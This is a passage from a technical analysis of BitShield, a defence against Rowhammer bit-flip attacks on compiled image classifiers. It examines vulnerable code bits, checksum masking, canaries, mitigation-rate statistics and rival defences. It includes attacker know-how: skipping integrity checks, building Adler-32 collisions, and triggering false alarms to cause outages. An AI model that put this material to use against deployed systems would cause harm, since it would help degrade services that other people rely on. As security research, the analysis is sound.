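The number of vulnerable bits also varied between builds of the same network. ResNet50 for CIFAR10 had 12,070 in one study and 8,091 in the other, although both used TVM version 0.9.0. When the researchers turned off AVX2, a set of instructions that process several numbers at once, the share of vulnerable bits in the second build rose from 2.59% to 4.09%. They suggest that the simpler replacement instructions have shorter codes that lie closer together, so a flip is more likely to produce another valid instruction.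 A figure such as 2.88% is therefore a rough guide to compiled models of this kind.

The two scans aren't independent evidence, either. They come from the same group, and their results for the three quantized models are identical.

The researchers examined 60 vulnerable bits in LeNet by hand to find out what goes wrong when they flip, and their breakdown covers 56 of them. The flip made the program skip part of a calculation in 22 cases, access data in the wrong place in 18, and access data a few bytes out of alignment in 14. In the other 2, it garbled the instructions that followed. In one example, a two-byte shift turned 0.69 into about 170 million, and numbers of that size then dominated the rest of the computation.

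These failures suggest why a semantic check might detect code corruption. Skipped calculations can leave zeros, which lower SIG's score, and misplaced bytes can create enormous values, which raise it. But some wrong results will be of ordinary size, and the hand analysis did not measure how often that happens.

### From the scan to real memory

The scans edited bits directly, which an attacker using Rowhammer cannot do. Chen and colleagues therefore also used Rowhammer to attack nine unprotected models on a server with an 8-gigabyte module of DDR4, a widely used type of main memory. They attacked each model five times, knowing its structure but not its weights. An average of 1.4 attempted flips reduced a model to random guessing. The first flip was enough in 71.1% of the runs, and 95.6% needed three or fewer. The maximum was four, for a quantized DenseNet121. ResNet50's accuracy fell from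 87.2% to 10%. None of the attacks crashed the program, so monitoring only for crashes would not have detected them.

The average of 1.4 flips is for carefully chosen bits, which took the researchers an average of 41.4 hours of computing per model to select. About 70% of the selected bits were vulnerable in the model under attack, compared with about 2% of bits picked at random. The selection can be reused for any model with the same structure, because many bits remain vulnerable whatever the weights are. The experiment shows that such attacks are possible on real hardware, but it used only one memory module, so it doesn't show how often they would succeed on other machines.

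An accidental flip is unlikely to hit a vulnerable code bit. ResNet50 has 23.5 million weights of 32 bits each, or 752 million bits, while its code in the BitShield scan had 343,248 bits. If every bit were equally likely to flip, a single flip would have about a one in 62,000 chance of hitting one of the 12,070 vulnerable code bits. Code corruption in such a model is therefore mainly a concern when an attacker chooses which bit to flip.

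### The scan of a shared library

OpenBLAS is a shared library that frameworks call for matrix calculations. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) scanned it for vulnerable conditional jumps, which are instructions that send the program one of two ways depending on a test, such as whether a loop has finished. They reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in the compiled library and ran ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Only 85 reversals lowered accuracy, and another 148 made the program crash or time out. The other 99.8% had no visible effect.

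Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that code is naturally resilient to random bit flips. The 85 harmful reversals make up 0.055% of the total. Comparing this rate with BitShield's 2.88% is of little use because the two measure different things.

One difference is that Chen and colleagues flipped every bit of every instruction, including the bits that hold addresses and constants, while Yan and colleagues made one particular change to one type of instruction. Many of the failures in LeNet, such as data written to the wrong place, came from instructions that the OpenBLAS scan did not change.

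The code also differs in how much of it runs. Most of a compiled model's code is likely to run for every image, because the model contains the operations its network needs. OpenBLAS serves many kinds of programs, and an image classifier uses only some of its routines. Reversing a jump that never runs cannot change the result. If ResNet-50 had used only 2,000 of the jumps, for example, the 85 harmful ones would have been 4.3% of the jumps it used.

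The OpenBLAS scan also used a broader definition of harm. It counted any loss of accuracy, while Chen and colleagues counted only a drop to the level of random guessing. The broader definition raises the OpenBLAS rate, so it cannot explain why that rate is so much lower.

In both scans, most single-bit flips left the model more accurate than random guessing. This is reassuring for accidental faults but less so for attacks, because an attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs only one damaging flip.

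FrameFlip, the attack on matrix libraries by Li and colleagues, works by reversing a single jump. The attacker needs to know which framework the victim uses but nothing about the model's structure or weights. Many models can share one library, so the attack can damage more than one. Li and colleagues found that flipping the same vulnerable bits was almost equally effective against different models.

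### A check that an attacker can skip

The scans expose a problem for any defence inside a compiled model. Its instructions sit beside the network's own, so if a bit flip can make the program skip a layer, the check can be skipped in the same way.

A checksum of the code can even cover the instructions that compare the checksum with its correct value, so a bit flip in those instructions produces a mismatch. But the mismatch has no effect if the flip makes the program skip the comparison or ignore its result. In the example of the function that ends early, a comparison later in that function never runs.

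A stronger checksum doesn't solve this, because the attacker doesn't need to forge the value. Adding another check to guard the first only increases the number of flips required, since the new check is also code. SIG has the same weakness if used alone, because an attacker could damage the network and also disable the instructions that measure the damage.

### Masking and unmasking

BitShield uses the code checksum in calculating SIG's score, so the score is right only if the checksum is right. The program does not test the checksum separately and then act on the result.

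It starts by masking some of the numbers that SIG needs, which means scrambling them with the correct checksum. Chen and colleagues call this checksum c₀, and the program contains it as a fixed number. The program then calculates the checksum of its code as it stands at runtime, c*, and uses that to unmask the numbers. If M is the masking operation, M⁻¹ the unmasking operation and W the original numbers, the condition is:

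M⁻¹(c*, M(c₀, W)) = W only when c* = c₀

In the formula, W stands for weights, but the code example masks the output of a layer that SIG reads. The principle is the same in both.

For M, BitShield uses XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. Applying XOR twice with the same number restores the original, so it can both mask and unmask.

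Suppose the digit reader's two features, 30 and 10, are stored as 8-bit whole numbers, and the correct checksum is 101. In binary, the first feature goes through these steps:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mask with the correct checksum, 101 | 00011110 XOR 01100101 | 01111011, or 123 |
| Unmask with the correct checksum, 101 | 01111011 XOR 01100101 | 00011110, or 30 |
| Unmask with a wrong checksum, 225 | 01111011 XOR 11100001 | 10011010, or 154 |

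The wrong checksum changes the other feature from 10 to 142, so SIG computes a total feature size of 296 instead of 40. With the earlier factor of 1.62, the score rises from 64.8 to about 480, far above the upper bound of 99. SIG then raises an alarm, even if the flip that changed the checksum had no effect on the network's answer.

But a wrong checksum doesn't always make the score abnormal, because the effect depends on which digits differ. If only the last digit were wrong, the features would come back as 31 and 11, and the score would be 68, which is normal. BitShield's real checksum has 32 bits, and changing one byte of code usually alters many of them, including some that line up with the bits that set the magnitude of a 32-bit floating-point number. The unmasked values are then likely to be far from the correct ones.

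The corrupted values can be far too large or far too small. Changing the second-highest magnitude bit turns 3 into about 5.5 × 10¹⁹, which SIG's upper bound catches, but it turns 1.5 into about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. If every feature were below 2, the score would fall almost to zero, and SIG would raise an alarm only if its lower bound were positive. Changing the highest magnitude bit turns 1.5 into NaN, which raises an alarm only if the defender has written the comparison so that NaN fails it. How well masking protects the code therefore depends on how well the defender has set up SIG's bounds.

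### Spreading the masking

If the masking were a single block of instructions, an attacker might disable it together with the unmasking. SIG would then work normally whatever the checksum was, because the numbers would never be scrambled. BitShield makes this harder by writing the masking as many simple operations and letting the compiler optimise them. The compiler unrolls loops, replacing repeated passes through a few instructions with a longer sequence, and merges the masking with neighbouring calculations. This scatters the masking throughout the layer that contains SIG.

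Unmasking remains a separate function because it has to calculate the current checksum. Skipping that function alone doesn't help the attacker, since the numbers stay scrambled and the score is still wrong. Disabling only some of the masking operations doesn't help either, because unmasking would then scramble numbers that the program never masked.

BitShield writes the correct checksum into the program after compilation. Writing a number into the code would normally change the code's checksum, so the calculation must either leave out the places where the checksum is stored or compensate for them. Chen and colleagues don't explain which it does. If it leaves those places out, a bit flip in one of the stored copies won't change c*, but it will usually still spoil the score, because the program will mask with one number and unmask with another.

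### The checksum canary

Before each layer runs, the checksum canary calculates the checksum of the code section and compares it with the stored value. If they differ, it deliberately crashes the program. Stopping early makes sense because later results are unpredictable once an instruction has changed, and the crash also alerts the operators.

An attacker can skip the canary as described above, but Chen and colleagues don't rely on it alone. If the attacker gets past it, the code checksum is still wrong when SIG unmasks its numbers. In tests on protected models, the canary and the checksum each stopped some attacks.

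The canary also stops the program for flips that would have done little harm. In the BitShield scan of ResNet50 for CIFAR10, more than 96% of the code bits were not vulnerable, yet a flip in nearly any of them would change the checksum. These extra stops are acceptable when accidental flips in the code are rare. However, anyone who can flip a code bit can take the service down by triggering the canary. Chen and colleagues assume that attackers want to avoid a crash, which would not be true of someone who wants an outage.

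Restarting the program may not be enough to recover. Li and colleagues point out that the operating system caches code files in memory and doesn't detect when Rowhammer changes the cached copy, so it keeps supplying the damaged version to programs that load the file. A compiled model loaded from that cache could crash after every restart until the operators clear the cache or reboot the machine.

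### How far the self-protection goes

Chen and colleagues concede that an attacker could in principle evade BitShield. Besides damaging the network, the attacker would have to bypass the canary, tamper with SIG's calculation and alter all the scattered masking and unmasking operations. The researchers consider this extremely unlikely because the bits that Rowhammer can flip are scattered across memory.

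Their hardware experiment supports this for current forms of Rowhammer. They found 17,366 flippable bits in the 256 megabytes of memory they searched, or about 8 in every million. Chen and colleagues also limit the attacker to one flip per page (a small block of memory) because of the limits of current techniques. The masking operations all belong to one layer, so many of them probably share a page, and an attacker limited to one flip there could not change them all. The argument is weaker for other ways of causing faults, such as lasers, and for future versions of Rowhammer that can flip more bits at once.

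A more basic gap is that the model's checksum doesn't cover the user's comparison of the score with the bounds if that code sits outside the compiled model. A bit flip there could suppress the alarm, however badly the masking had spoiled the score. BitShield moves this yes-or-no decision out of the model but doesn't remove it. Moving it still helps, because the user can make the comparison on a separate machine, out of reach of an attacker who shares the model's memory.

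Chen and colleagues chose the Adler-32 checksum because it is simple and fast. It keeps two running totals. The first adds up the bytes, and the second adds up the successive values of the first, so earlier bytes are counted more times in the second. Changing any one byte always changes the first total, so Adler-32 detects any flip of a single bit in the code it covers.

However, several changes can cancel out. Suppose three neighbouring bytes are 10, 20 and 30. Their plain sum is 60, and they add 3 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 30 = 100 to the second total, plus an amount that depends only on the later bytes and the plain sum. If the bytes become 11, 18 and 31, the plain sum is still 60 and the weighted sum is still 33 + 36 + 31 = 100, so the checksum stays the same. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but anyone with a copy of the program can work out which changes cancel.

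If the checksum stayed correct, the canary would not detect the change and the unmasking would work. Only SIG's measurement of the decision itself could then detect the damage. The attacker would still need flippable bits in exactly the right places, and the altered instructions would have to run without crashing. A cryptographic hash would make cancelling changes impractical, because it is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. It would usually take longer to compute, and the program would repeat that delay before every layer.

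The checksum covers only the compiled model's own code. This is often enough, because a compiled model typically contains all of its operations and doesn't call outside libraries. But Yan and colleagues note that some compiled models call them for basic arithmetic, and say that no existing defence covers bit flips in such libraries. If FrameFlip corrupted a library that the model used, the model's own code would be intact, so the canary would find a correct checksum and the unmasking would restore the right numbers. SIG could raise an alarm only if the damage moved its score outside the bounds.

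The defender can close this gap by copying the routines into the compiled model when building it, which is called static linking. The checksum then covers them along with the rest of the code. Li and colleagues assume that the victim doesn't do this. FrameFlip depends on the library being a separate file that several programs share. With static linking, the attacker cannot find the exact location of the vulnerable bits. Static linking also makes the compiled file larger, which is why Li and colleagues expect most developers to keep their libraries separate.

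## Simulated attacks on protected models: what the 97.51% mitigation rate measures

Chen and colleagues simulated 7,500 attacks on models with BitShield built in. In 187 of them, or 2.49%, the attacker lowered the model's accuracy by at least 3% without causing an alarm or a crash. The remaining 97.51% is the mitigation rate. This rate reflects more than the semantic check, because about a third of all the attempts ended before the attacker flipped any bits, and two of the three simulated attackers targeted the code, where BitShield also uses checksums.

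### Memory, models and attackers

The tests used the ten unquantized models from the fault scan and five simulated memory platforms. The platforms' densities of flippable bits came from Blacksmith, a survey of 40 DDR4 modules from four manufacturers. Four platforms each have the average density for a different manufacturer, and the fifth has the density of the most vulnerable module in the survey.

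| Platform | Flippable bits per million | Flippable bits in 256 MB | Chance that a given bit can be flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron average | 0.16 | 340 | 0.5% |
| Hynix average | 0.39 | 840 | 1.3% |
| Kingston average | 3.04 | 6,500 | 9.5% |
| Samsung average | 26.40 | 57,000 | 58% |
| Most vulnerable module | 64.54 | 139,000 | 88% |

The densities come from the paper, and the other two columns are calculated from them. Each simulated attacker could search 256 megabytes, which is 65,536 pages of 4 kilobytes. To flip a particular bit of the model, the attacker needs a page with a cell in the same position that flips in the right direction, as about half of flippable cells do. On the most vulnerable module, the 65,536 pages have an average of 2.1 suitable cells for any given position, and the chance of there being none is about 12%.

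For each platform, the researchers generated 50 modules with flippable bits in different random places. Every attacker tried every model on all 250 modules, for a total of 2,500 attempts per attacker. The simulation favours the attacker because moving the model's data to the chosen place in memory always works, and the attacker can reuse the same flippable cells as often as necessary. Real attackers often fail to move the data to the right place. Chen and colleagues estimate that searching 256 megabytes of real memory takes about 17.5 hours.

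All three attackers are adaptive. The aggressive code attacker picks the instruction bits that do the most damage. The stealthy code attacker picks the ones that do the least damage while still lowering accuracy by 3%. The weight attacker searches for damaging weight bits in up to 20 rounds and avoids the bits that most influence SIG's score. If BitShield still detects the attack, the attacker avoids a larger share of the bits in the next round.

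The test set for accuracy appears to have been small. The starting accuracies of all nine ten-class models correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 130. For example, 99.23% is 129 out of 130, and 87.69% is 114 out of 130. If the researchers used 130 images, a 3% loss means four more mistakes. They may also have checked for alarms on the same images. In that case, corruption that sets off an alarm on one image in a thousand would usually have counted as undetected, although it would set off an alarm within minutes in a service that classifies a million images a day.

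### Success rates with and without BitShield

| Attacker | Success without BitShield | Success with BitShield | Accuracy after success, without | Accuracy after success, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, code | 100% | 0% | 12.69% | – |
| Stealthy, code | 100% | 0% | 80.37% | – |
| Weights | 96.24% | 7.48% | 10.95% | 54.10% |
| Average | 98.75% | 2.49% | – | – |

The 97.51% average counts each attacker equally, and two of the three attackers corrupt code. For weight corruption alone, the mitigation rate is 92.52%, which is the more relevant figure for someone mainly worried about corrupted weights. Adding a third code attacker with the same result as the other two would have raised the average to 98.13% without any improvement in BitShield.

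Even the 92.52% includes some attacks that would have failed without BitShield. On the unprotected models, 94 of the 2,500 weight attacks failed, which would count as a mitigation rate of 3.76%. BitShield reduced the number of successful weight attacks from 2,406 to 187, a fall of 92.2%, so correcting for these failures changes the rate only slightly.

The combined average has already caused some confusion. Yan and colleagues compare their defence with BitShield on code attacks against ResNet50 for ImageNet, and give BitShield a mitigation rate of 97.9%. This matches the average that Chen and colleagues report for that model over all three attackers, but they report 100% against the two code attackers.

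Results for weight corruption also differ widely between models. BitShield missed 62 of 250 attacks on GoogLeNet for CIFAR10 (24.8%), 40 on ResNet50 for CIFAR10 (16.0%) and 32 on DenseNet121 for MNIST (12.8%). These three models account for 134 of the 187 successful attacks. Between 1.2% and 6.4% of attacks succeeded on each of the other seven models.

Neither the network nor the dataset explains the pattern. CIFAR10 gave the worst results for two networks, but only 2.8% of attacks succeeded on DenseNet121 with the same dataset. The recorded bounds may be the reason, but Chen and colleagues don't publish them. An average over ten other models is a poor guide to how well a particular model is protected, so a defender would have to test the model in use.

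The researchers also state in a footnote that BitShield mitigates 91.5% of attacks "with 99% confidence", but they don't show the calculation. Treating all 7,500 attempts as independent would give about 97.1%. A more cautious figure is reasonable because the 250 attempts by one attacker on one model differ only in which bits the memory can flip. Those attempts show how much the mitigation rate depends on the memory. The tests covered only ten models from three families, so they can't establish how the rate would vary across other networks.

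### How much damage the successful attacks did

After successful weight attacks, the protected models had an average accuracy of 54.10%, compared with 10.95% for the unprotected ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can no longer reduce a protected model to guessing. The 54.10% average counts every model equally, regardless of how many attacks succeeded on it. If each of the 187 successful attacks is counted equally instead, the average is 58.7%.

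Some of the missed damage was severe. The accuracy of DenseNet121 for MNIST fell from 99.23% to an average of 37.31%, and that of ResNet50 for Fashion-MNIST fell from 88.46% to 31.25%. The test counted an attack as successful only if it raised no alarm, so both drops went undetected. At the other extreme, GoogLeNet for MNIST kept an accuracy of 90.00%.

SIG's upper bound probably explains the smaller losses. To avoid an alarm, an attacker has to choose flips that keep the total size of the features close to normal. These flips usually do less harm, but they can still mix up the features enough to cause many wrong answers.

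### What stopped the other attacks

| Outcome | Code attacks | Weight attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker found no usable bits | 2,346 | 88 | 2,434 (32.5%) |
| SIG raised an alarm | 1,254 | 2,225 | 3,479 (46.4%) |
| Canary stopped the program | 1,257 | – | 1,257 (16.8%) |
| Damage was too small | 143 | 0 | 143 (1.9%) |
| Attack succeeded | 0 | 187 | 187 (2.5%) |
| Total | 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |

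In 2,434 attempts, the attacker planned the attack, found no bits that would work, and gave up. BitShield detected 4,736 of the 5,066 attacks that went ahead, a detection rate of 93.5%, which is four percentage points below the mitigation rate.

BitShield accounts for most of the abandoned code attacks. On unprotected models, both code attackers found usable bits every time. With BitShield in place, they discarded any bit that would trigger the defence, and in 2,346 cases no usable bits remained. Many of the 88 abandoned weight attacks, however, probably failed because the memory had too few suitable cells, since a similar number (94) failed without any defence.

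Chen and colleagues don't explain why BitShield then detected 2,511 of the code attacks that went ahead. They describe an attacker who tests each bit on a private copy of the model and keeps only those that don't trigger BitShield, so an attack made of these bits shouldn't trigger it later either. The bits may behave differently in combination, or the final test may have used other images.

The code attackers found no usable bits in 71% of attempts on GoogLeNet, 57% on DenseNet121 and 21% on ResNet50. ResNet50's low rate is surprising because it had the fewest vulnerable code bits in the fault scan. ResNet50 also accounted for all 143 attacks that did too little damage and 1,049 of the 1,257 that the canary stopped. On the other two networks, SIG detected 868 of the 1,076 code attacks that went ahead.

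Chen and colleagues infer from this breakdown that both components are necessary, but the counts show only which component reacted first. The canary runs before each layer, so it often stops the program before SIG can calculate a score. SIG might have detected many or few of the same attacks. Testing whether both components are necessary would require repeating the attacks with each one switched off in turn.

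### How much of the result comes from semantics

SIG raised an alarm in 46.4% of all attempts, but its 1,254 alarms on code attacks have two possible causes, and the alarm is the same for both. The damaged instructions may have produced an abnormal decision, or the decision may have been normal and a wrong code checksum may have corrupted the score through masking.

The researchers could have separated the two causes by running the code attacks on models with SIG but without masking and the canary, but they report no such run. The share of code corruption that a semantic check would detect by itself is therefore unknown. The number of detected attacks could be close to zero, or well above the 1,254 alarms if some of the attacks that the canary stopped would also have produced abnormal decisions.

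*Artifact for “BitShield”* links to the code and to scripts that other researchers could use to repeat the tests. The BitShield researchers keep the model weights, compiled programs and results, nearly 50 gigabytes of data, on an internal server and provide access on request. According to the page, the code runs without these files.

The weight attacks give much clearer evidence because they leave the instructions unchanged, so the code checksum stays correct and the unmasking restores the right numbers. All 2,225 alarms in these attacks must therefore have come from SIG's measurement of the decision. That is 92.2% of the 2,412 weight attacks that went ahead. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues likewise show the 92.52% mitigation rate directly after describing the gradient measurement and before introducing the checksums.

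### Attackers who avoid more of the revealing bits

The weight attacker succeeds more often when it is allowed to avoid a larger share of the bits that influence SIG. Chen and colleagues call the largest permitted share the maximum evasion fraction. When this fraction is zero or small, the success rate is close to 0%. At 0.9, the success rate rises to 15.29%, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is a little under 30%. The average accuracy after a successful attack stays near 53% at every setting.

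Without adaptive attackers, the test would have been misleading because SIG would have seemed almost perfect. The mitigation rate also depends on the settings. Averaging the 15.29% with two code attackers at 0% gives a mitigation rate of 94.9% instead of 97.51%. The paper doesn't state which maximum it used for the main result.

The attacker in these tests probably wasn't the strongest possible. It estimates a bit's influence on SIG from a gradient, which describes the effect of a tiny change, while flipping one bit can multiply a weight by an enormous factor. It may therefore avoid some bits that it could flip without being detected and keep some that lead to detection. The description of the search also mentions only the layers' weights, not their biases, although a very large bias in the last layer is one of the changes that SIG's formula is least able to detect.

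Chen and colleagues anticipate the objection that an expert could find a better attack strategy. They reply that devising one is hard for real attackers too, that their own search for vulnerable code bits is automatic where an earlier study relied on manual analysis, and that many of their simulated attacks got past part of BitShield. These points support the claim that the simulated attackers were competent. But the same team built the defence and designed the attacks, and no outside team looked for weaknesses they had overlooked.

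### The cost in running time

BitShield increased the time per image by an average of 2.47% on a server with a 32-core processor. GoogLeNet slowed down least, by 0.43% to 0.97%. The increase was between 1.87% and 2.76% for DenseNet121 and for ResNet50 on the three small datasets. DenseNet121 has more than four times as much code as ResNet50, so the overhead does not simply grow with program size.

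ResNet50 for ImageNet was the exception, with its time per image rising 8.22%, from 33.21 to 35.94 milliseconds. Without this model, the average overhead would be 1.83%. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher overhead to the last layer, which has 1,000 classes instead of ten and therefore gives SIG more to calculate. They point out that the overhead was only about 3.6 times as high with a hundred times as many classes.

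Calculating the score differently could remove much of this overhead. The gradient for a last layer with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has about two million entries. The closed form gives the same total by adding up the sizes of the 2,048 features, adding up the sizes of the 1,000 differences in probability, and multiplying the two sums. The program would still have to mask and unmask SIG's inputs and compute the code checksums. The time saved would depend on how the compiler handles the present calculation, which the published timings don't show.

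### Wider bounds and false alarms

The factor e sets how far SIG's bounds extend beyond the scores of the training images. Chen and colleagues varied e for ResNet50 on CIFAR10 and GoogLeNet on MNIST, using the most vulnerable memory platform. In the table, a mis-flag is an alarm on an image from another dataset. The last column compares the success of weight attacks with the result at e = 0.3.

| e | False alarms, ResNet50 | False alarms, GoogLeNet | Mis-flags, ResNet50 | Mis-flags, GoogLeNet | Change in weight-attack success |
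|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0% | 0.20% | 6.93% | 6.16% | None |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 1.32% | 0.01% | – |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0.81% | 0% | None |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.37% | 0% | None |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.27% | 0% | None |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | GoogLeNet: +8 points |

The success rate of code attacks did not change at any setting. The success rate of weight attacks rose only with the widest bounds and only for GoogLeNet, by eight percentage points. If the researchers again used 50 modules, each attack accounts for two points, so the rise means four more successes. Smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed in a test of this size.

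At e = 0, the bounds are exactly the lowest and highest training scores, yet SIG detected no more attacks than at e = 0.3. The attacks it missed must mostly have produced scores within the range of the training images. To catch them, a defender would need a different measurement, or bounds so tight that they also excluded some of the training images.

There were no false alarms at e = 0.3 or above on the CIFAR10 and MNIST test sets, which have 10,000 images each. At 95% confidence, each model's true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 0.03%, or 300 alarms per million images. A model with that rate would have a 5% chance of raising no alarms in 10,000 images, since (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

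The 0.20% for GoogLeNet at e = 0, or about 20 images, is also a reason for some caution. If the test images came from exactly the same source as MNIST's 60,000 training images, each would have a 2 in 60,001 chance of scoring outside the range of training scores, and the expected number would be about a third of an image rather than 20. Either the network responds somewhat differently to new digits than to those it was trained on, or the bounds came from far fewer than 60,000 images. The bounds clearly need a margin beyond the training scores, and images in a real service will usually differ from the training data more than a test set does.

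Someone could also set off false alarms on purpose. Chen and colleagues conclude that a crafted image couldn't crash a protected service, because only a change in the code triggers the canary. They accept that crafted images might make SIG raise an alarm, but argue that this would only reveal the attacker. That is true if the operators investigate the alarm. But if they restart or withdraw the model after every alarm, someone with no access to its memory could interrupt the service by sending it crafted images.

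### Images from other datasets

To test SIG on unusual inputs, Chen and colleagues gave the CIFAR10 model handwritten digits and the MNIST model small photographs, and gave both models images from ten ImageNet classes. At e = 0.3, SIG raised an alarm on 1.32% of these images for ResNet50 and 0.01% for GoogLeNet. They see these low alarm rates as a strength, because a service will receive all kinds of pictures.

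But the same result shows how coarse the record of normal decisions is. The network must assign one of the ten digits even to a photograph of a frog, which has no correct answer among them, and SIG accepted 99.99% of such decisions as resembling those made on the training data. It still accepted about 93% at e = 0, where the recorded range is not widened. SIG's broad acceptance therefore comes mainly from the recorded range itself, and widening it by 30% adds only a little.

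This is expected from the closed form, since the score depends mostly on the total size of the features. A photograph can easily produce features of ordinary total size in a digit classifier, even though the individual features are quite unlike those for any digit.

This tolerance can also let corruption go undetected. SIG's good results against weight attacks suggest that much of the damage in those tests was crude enough to move the features' total far outside the normal range, but the 187 successful attacks show that subtler damage also occurs. Narrower bounds or a more detailed record might detect more of it, but they would probably also flag more of the legitimate images that SIG now lets through.

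### Conditions outside the tests

The researchers' Rowhammer experiment on a real server used only unprotected models, so the evidence for BitShield comes from simulated memory. That simulated memory may also have fewer flippable bits than some real modules. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Blacksmith survey but gives a range of 0.11 to 2,065 flippable bits per million, with a median of 33, while the highest density in the BitShield tests was 64.54. Much of the gap probably comes from different counting methods, since Abumandour and colleagues include only the bits in rows hammered in the survey.

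A higher density of flippable cells would make it easier to flip any one bit, but tampering with the masking would remain very difficult. Chen and colleagues report that no simulated attacker found enough flippable bits to tamper with it on any platform. A rough calculation supports this. To change two particular bits in the same page of memory, an attacker needs a page with flippable cells in both positions. At the highest density tested, the chance that 256 megabytes contains such a page is about 1 in 15,000. Even at 2,065 flippable cells per million, it is about 7%, and each additional bit the attacker must change reduces it roughly a thousandfold. The calculation assumes that flippable cells are scattered at random and that the masking operations the attacker must change share a page.

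The definition of success also leaves out some harmful attacks. A backdoor that hardly affects accuracy on ordinary images would count as a failed attack. Chen and colleagues left out targeted attacks on the weights, which aim at particular wrong answers, because the Rowhammer version can flip only one bit per page. That limit makes the attacker weaker at causing general damage, but it is little evidence of whether SIG would detect a small, deliberate change in a few answers.

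The tests didn't include accidental faults either. Accidental flips can hit the bits that influence SIG, which the weight attacker avoids, so harmful ones should be easier to detect than the attacker's. But most accidental flips do little or no damage, and SIG will normally miss those. To measure the detection rate for harmful accidental flips, a defender would have to simulate random flips and keep those that lower accuracy.

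All ten models classify images and use ordinary floating-point weights. Chen and colleagues explain that deep-learning compilers did not yet fully support other types, such as the recurrent networks used for language. Their tests don't show what range of scores a language model would produce, or how many false alarms it would cause with tens of thousands of possible next words instead of ten classes. BitShield also protects only compiled models. Abumandour and colleagues point out that this excludes the many networks that run in general-purpose frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and llama.cpp.

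## Other defences against the same corruption

Several other defences don't rely on a record of normal decisions. Some check the weights for changes, as a checksum does. Others try to make an attacker's bit flips harmless rather than detect them. Chen and colleagues compare BitShield with three such defences and report that it has the second-highest mitigation rate of the four, but the rates don't come from a common test.

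### Fingerprints, decoys and early exits

Before deployment, DeepAttest trains the network a little further to hide a fingerprint in its weights. The fingerprint could, for example, be the signs of the sums of certain groups of weights. At runtime, as Yan and colleagues describe it, DeepAttest compares the fingerprint with a clean one from a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor and its memory that other programs can't read or change. With this example fingerprint, a bit flip that changed a weight from 0.5 to 0.50000006 would almost never change a sign, while one that produced an enormous weight probably would. A harmful flip could still go unnoticed if every sum kept its sign.

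NeuroPots plants decoy weights for attackers to target. Attackers usually search for weights with large gradients, since changing those does the most damage. According to *Crossfire* (2025), a paper on defending a different kind of network, NeuroPots creates these decoys by rescaling selected neurons, the units that each compute one of a layer's outputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 and the next layer multiplies this by a weight of 0.5, which gives 1. If the defender raises the output to 10 and lowers the weight to 0.1, the product is still 1, but the weight's gradient is five times as large. A bit flip that adds 0.6 to the weight now adds 6 to the next layer's sum instead of 1.2.

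NeuroPots uses checksums to detect changes to its decoy weights. When a decoy weight changes, NeuroPots can restore the original from a clean copy in protected memory, whereas BitShield can only raise an alarm or stop the program. Storing the checksums and the copy requires extra hardware or system support. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) reports experiments in which networks trained to tolerate changed weights needed 60–80% fewer decoys for the same protection.

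The decoys work only if the attacker targets them, and an accidental flip hits one only by chance. *Crossfire* points out that choosing decoys at random can also miss important neurons or include inactive ones. An inactive neuron outputs zero, so multiplying its output by five does nothing to attract an attacker.

*Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attaches small extra classifiers to the earlier layers, so that the network can produce an answer before the final layer. For each image, the program picks three to five of these exits at random and takes the answer from the first one whose confidence reaches a set threshold. Suppose it picks exits 2, 7 and 11, and the threshold is 95%. If exit 2 is 80% confident and exit 7 is 97% confident, the answer comes from exit 7, and a corrupted weight in layer 9 has no effect on it.

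A bit flip in an early layer still affects every later exit, so in Aegis, Wang and colleagues also train the exits on the outputs of a deliberately damaged copy of the network. They don't change the original weights. Because many images skip the later layers, Aegis cut the running time on two small devices to between 46.1% and 59.4% of normal, although the extra classifiers at the exits take up memory.

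Aegis works best when the exits share the images evenly, so that no exit is worth targeting. That balance may depend on the task. In a student project, *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) found that most handwritten digits left through the early exits, because digits are easy to recognise. They also found that training the exits on rotated, blurred and partly erased images usually protected them better than training them on the damaged copy of the network.

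### The comparison with BitShield

| Defence | Added running time | Accuracy loss (points) | Mitigation rate, weight corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAttest | 7.20% | 0.09 or less | 90.00% |
| NeuroPots | 3.93% | 1.38 | 100.00% |
| Aegis | None (faster) | 1.24 | 63.76% |
| BitShield | 2.47% | 0 | 92.52% |

Chen and colleagues don't state whether they ran the other defences themselves, but their figures for Aegis almost certainly come from the results Wang and colleagues published. Wang and colleagues list 24 success rates for adaptive attackers, which average 36.24%. Subtracting this from 100% gives 63.76%, exactly the figure Chen and colleagues report. The eight accuracy losses Wang and colleagues list average 1.24 points, which also matches exactly. Chen and colleagues also say that deep-learning compilers can't build Aegis into a compiled model, so they couldn't have tested it under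 the same conditions as BitShield.

Those conditions matter a great deal when comparing the Aegis and BitShield results. The attackers in the Aegis tests tried to force particular wrong answers, either for images with a trigger or for one chosen image, and BitShield's tests left out such attacks on the weights. The Aegis attackers could flip any 50 bits, while BitShield's simulated attackers could flip only the vulnerable cells in a given memory module. The success rates also measure different things. For example, the Aegis rate for trigger attacks is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's answer, while BitShield's rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed.

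Wang and colleagues' attacks succeeded 83.5% of the time on average against undefended networks, so Aegis more than halved their success rate. Attackers who ignored the exits succeeded only 16.3% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues also carried out one of these attacks with Rowhammer on real memory. With ten bit flips, it succeeded 77.8% of the time without Aegis and 2.0% of the time with it.

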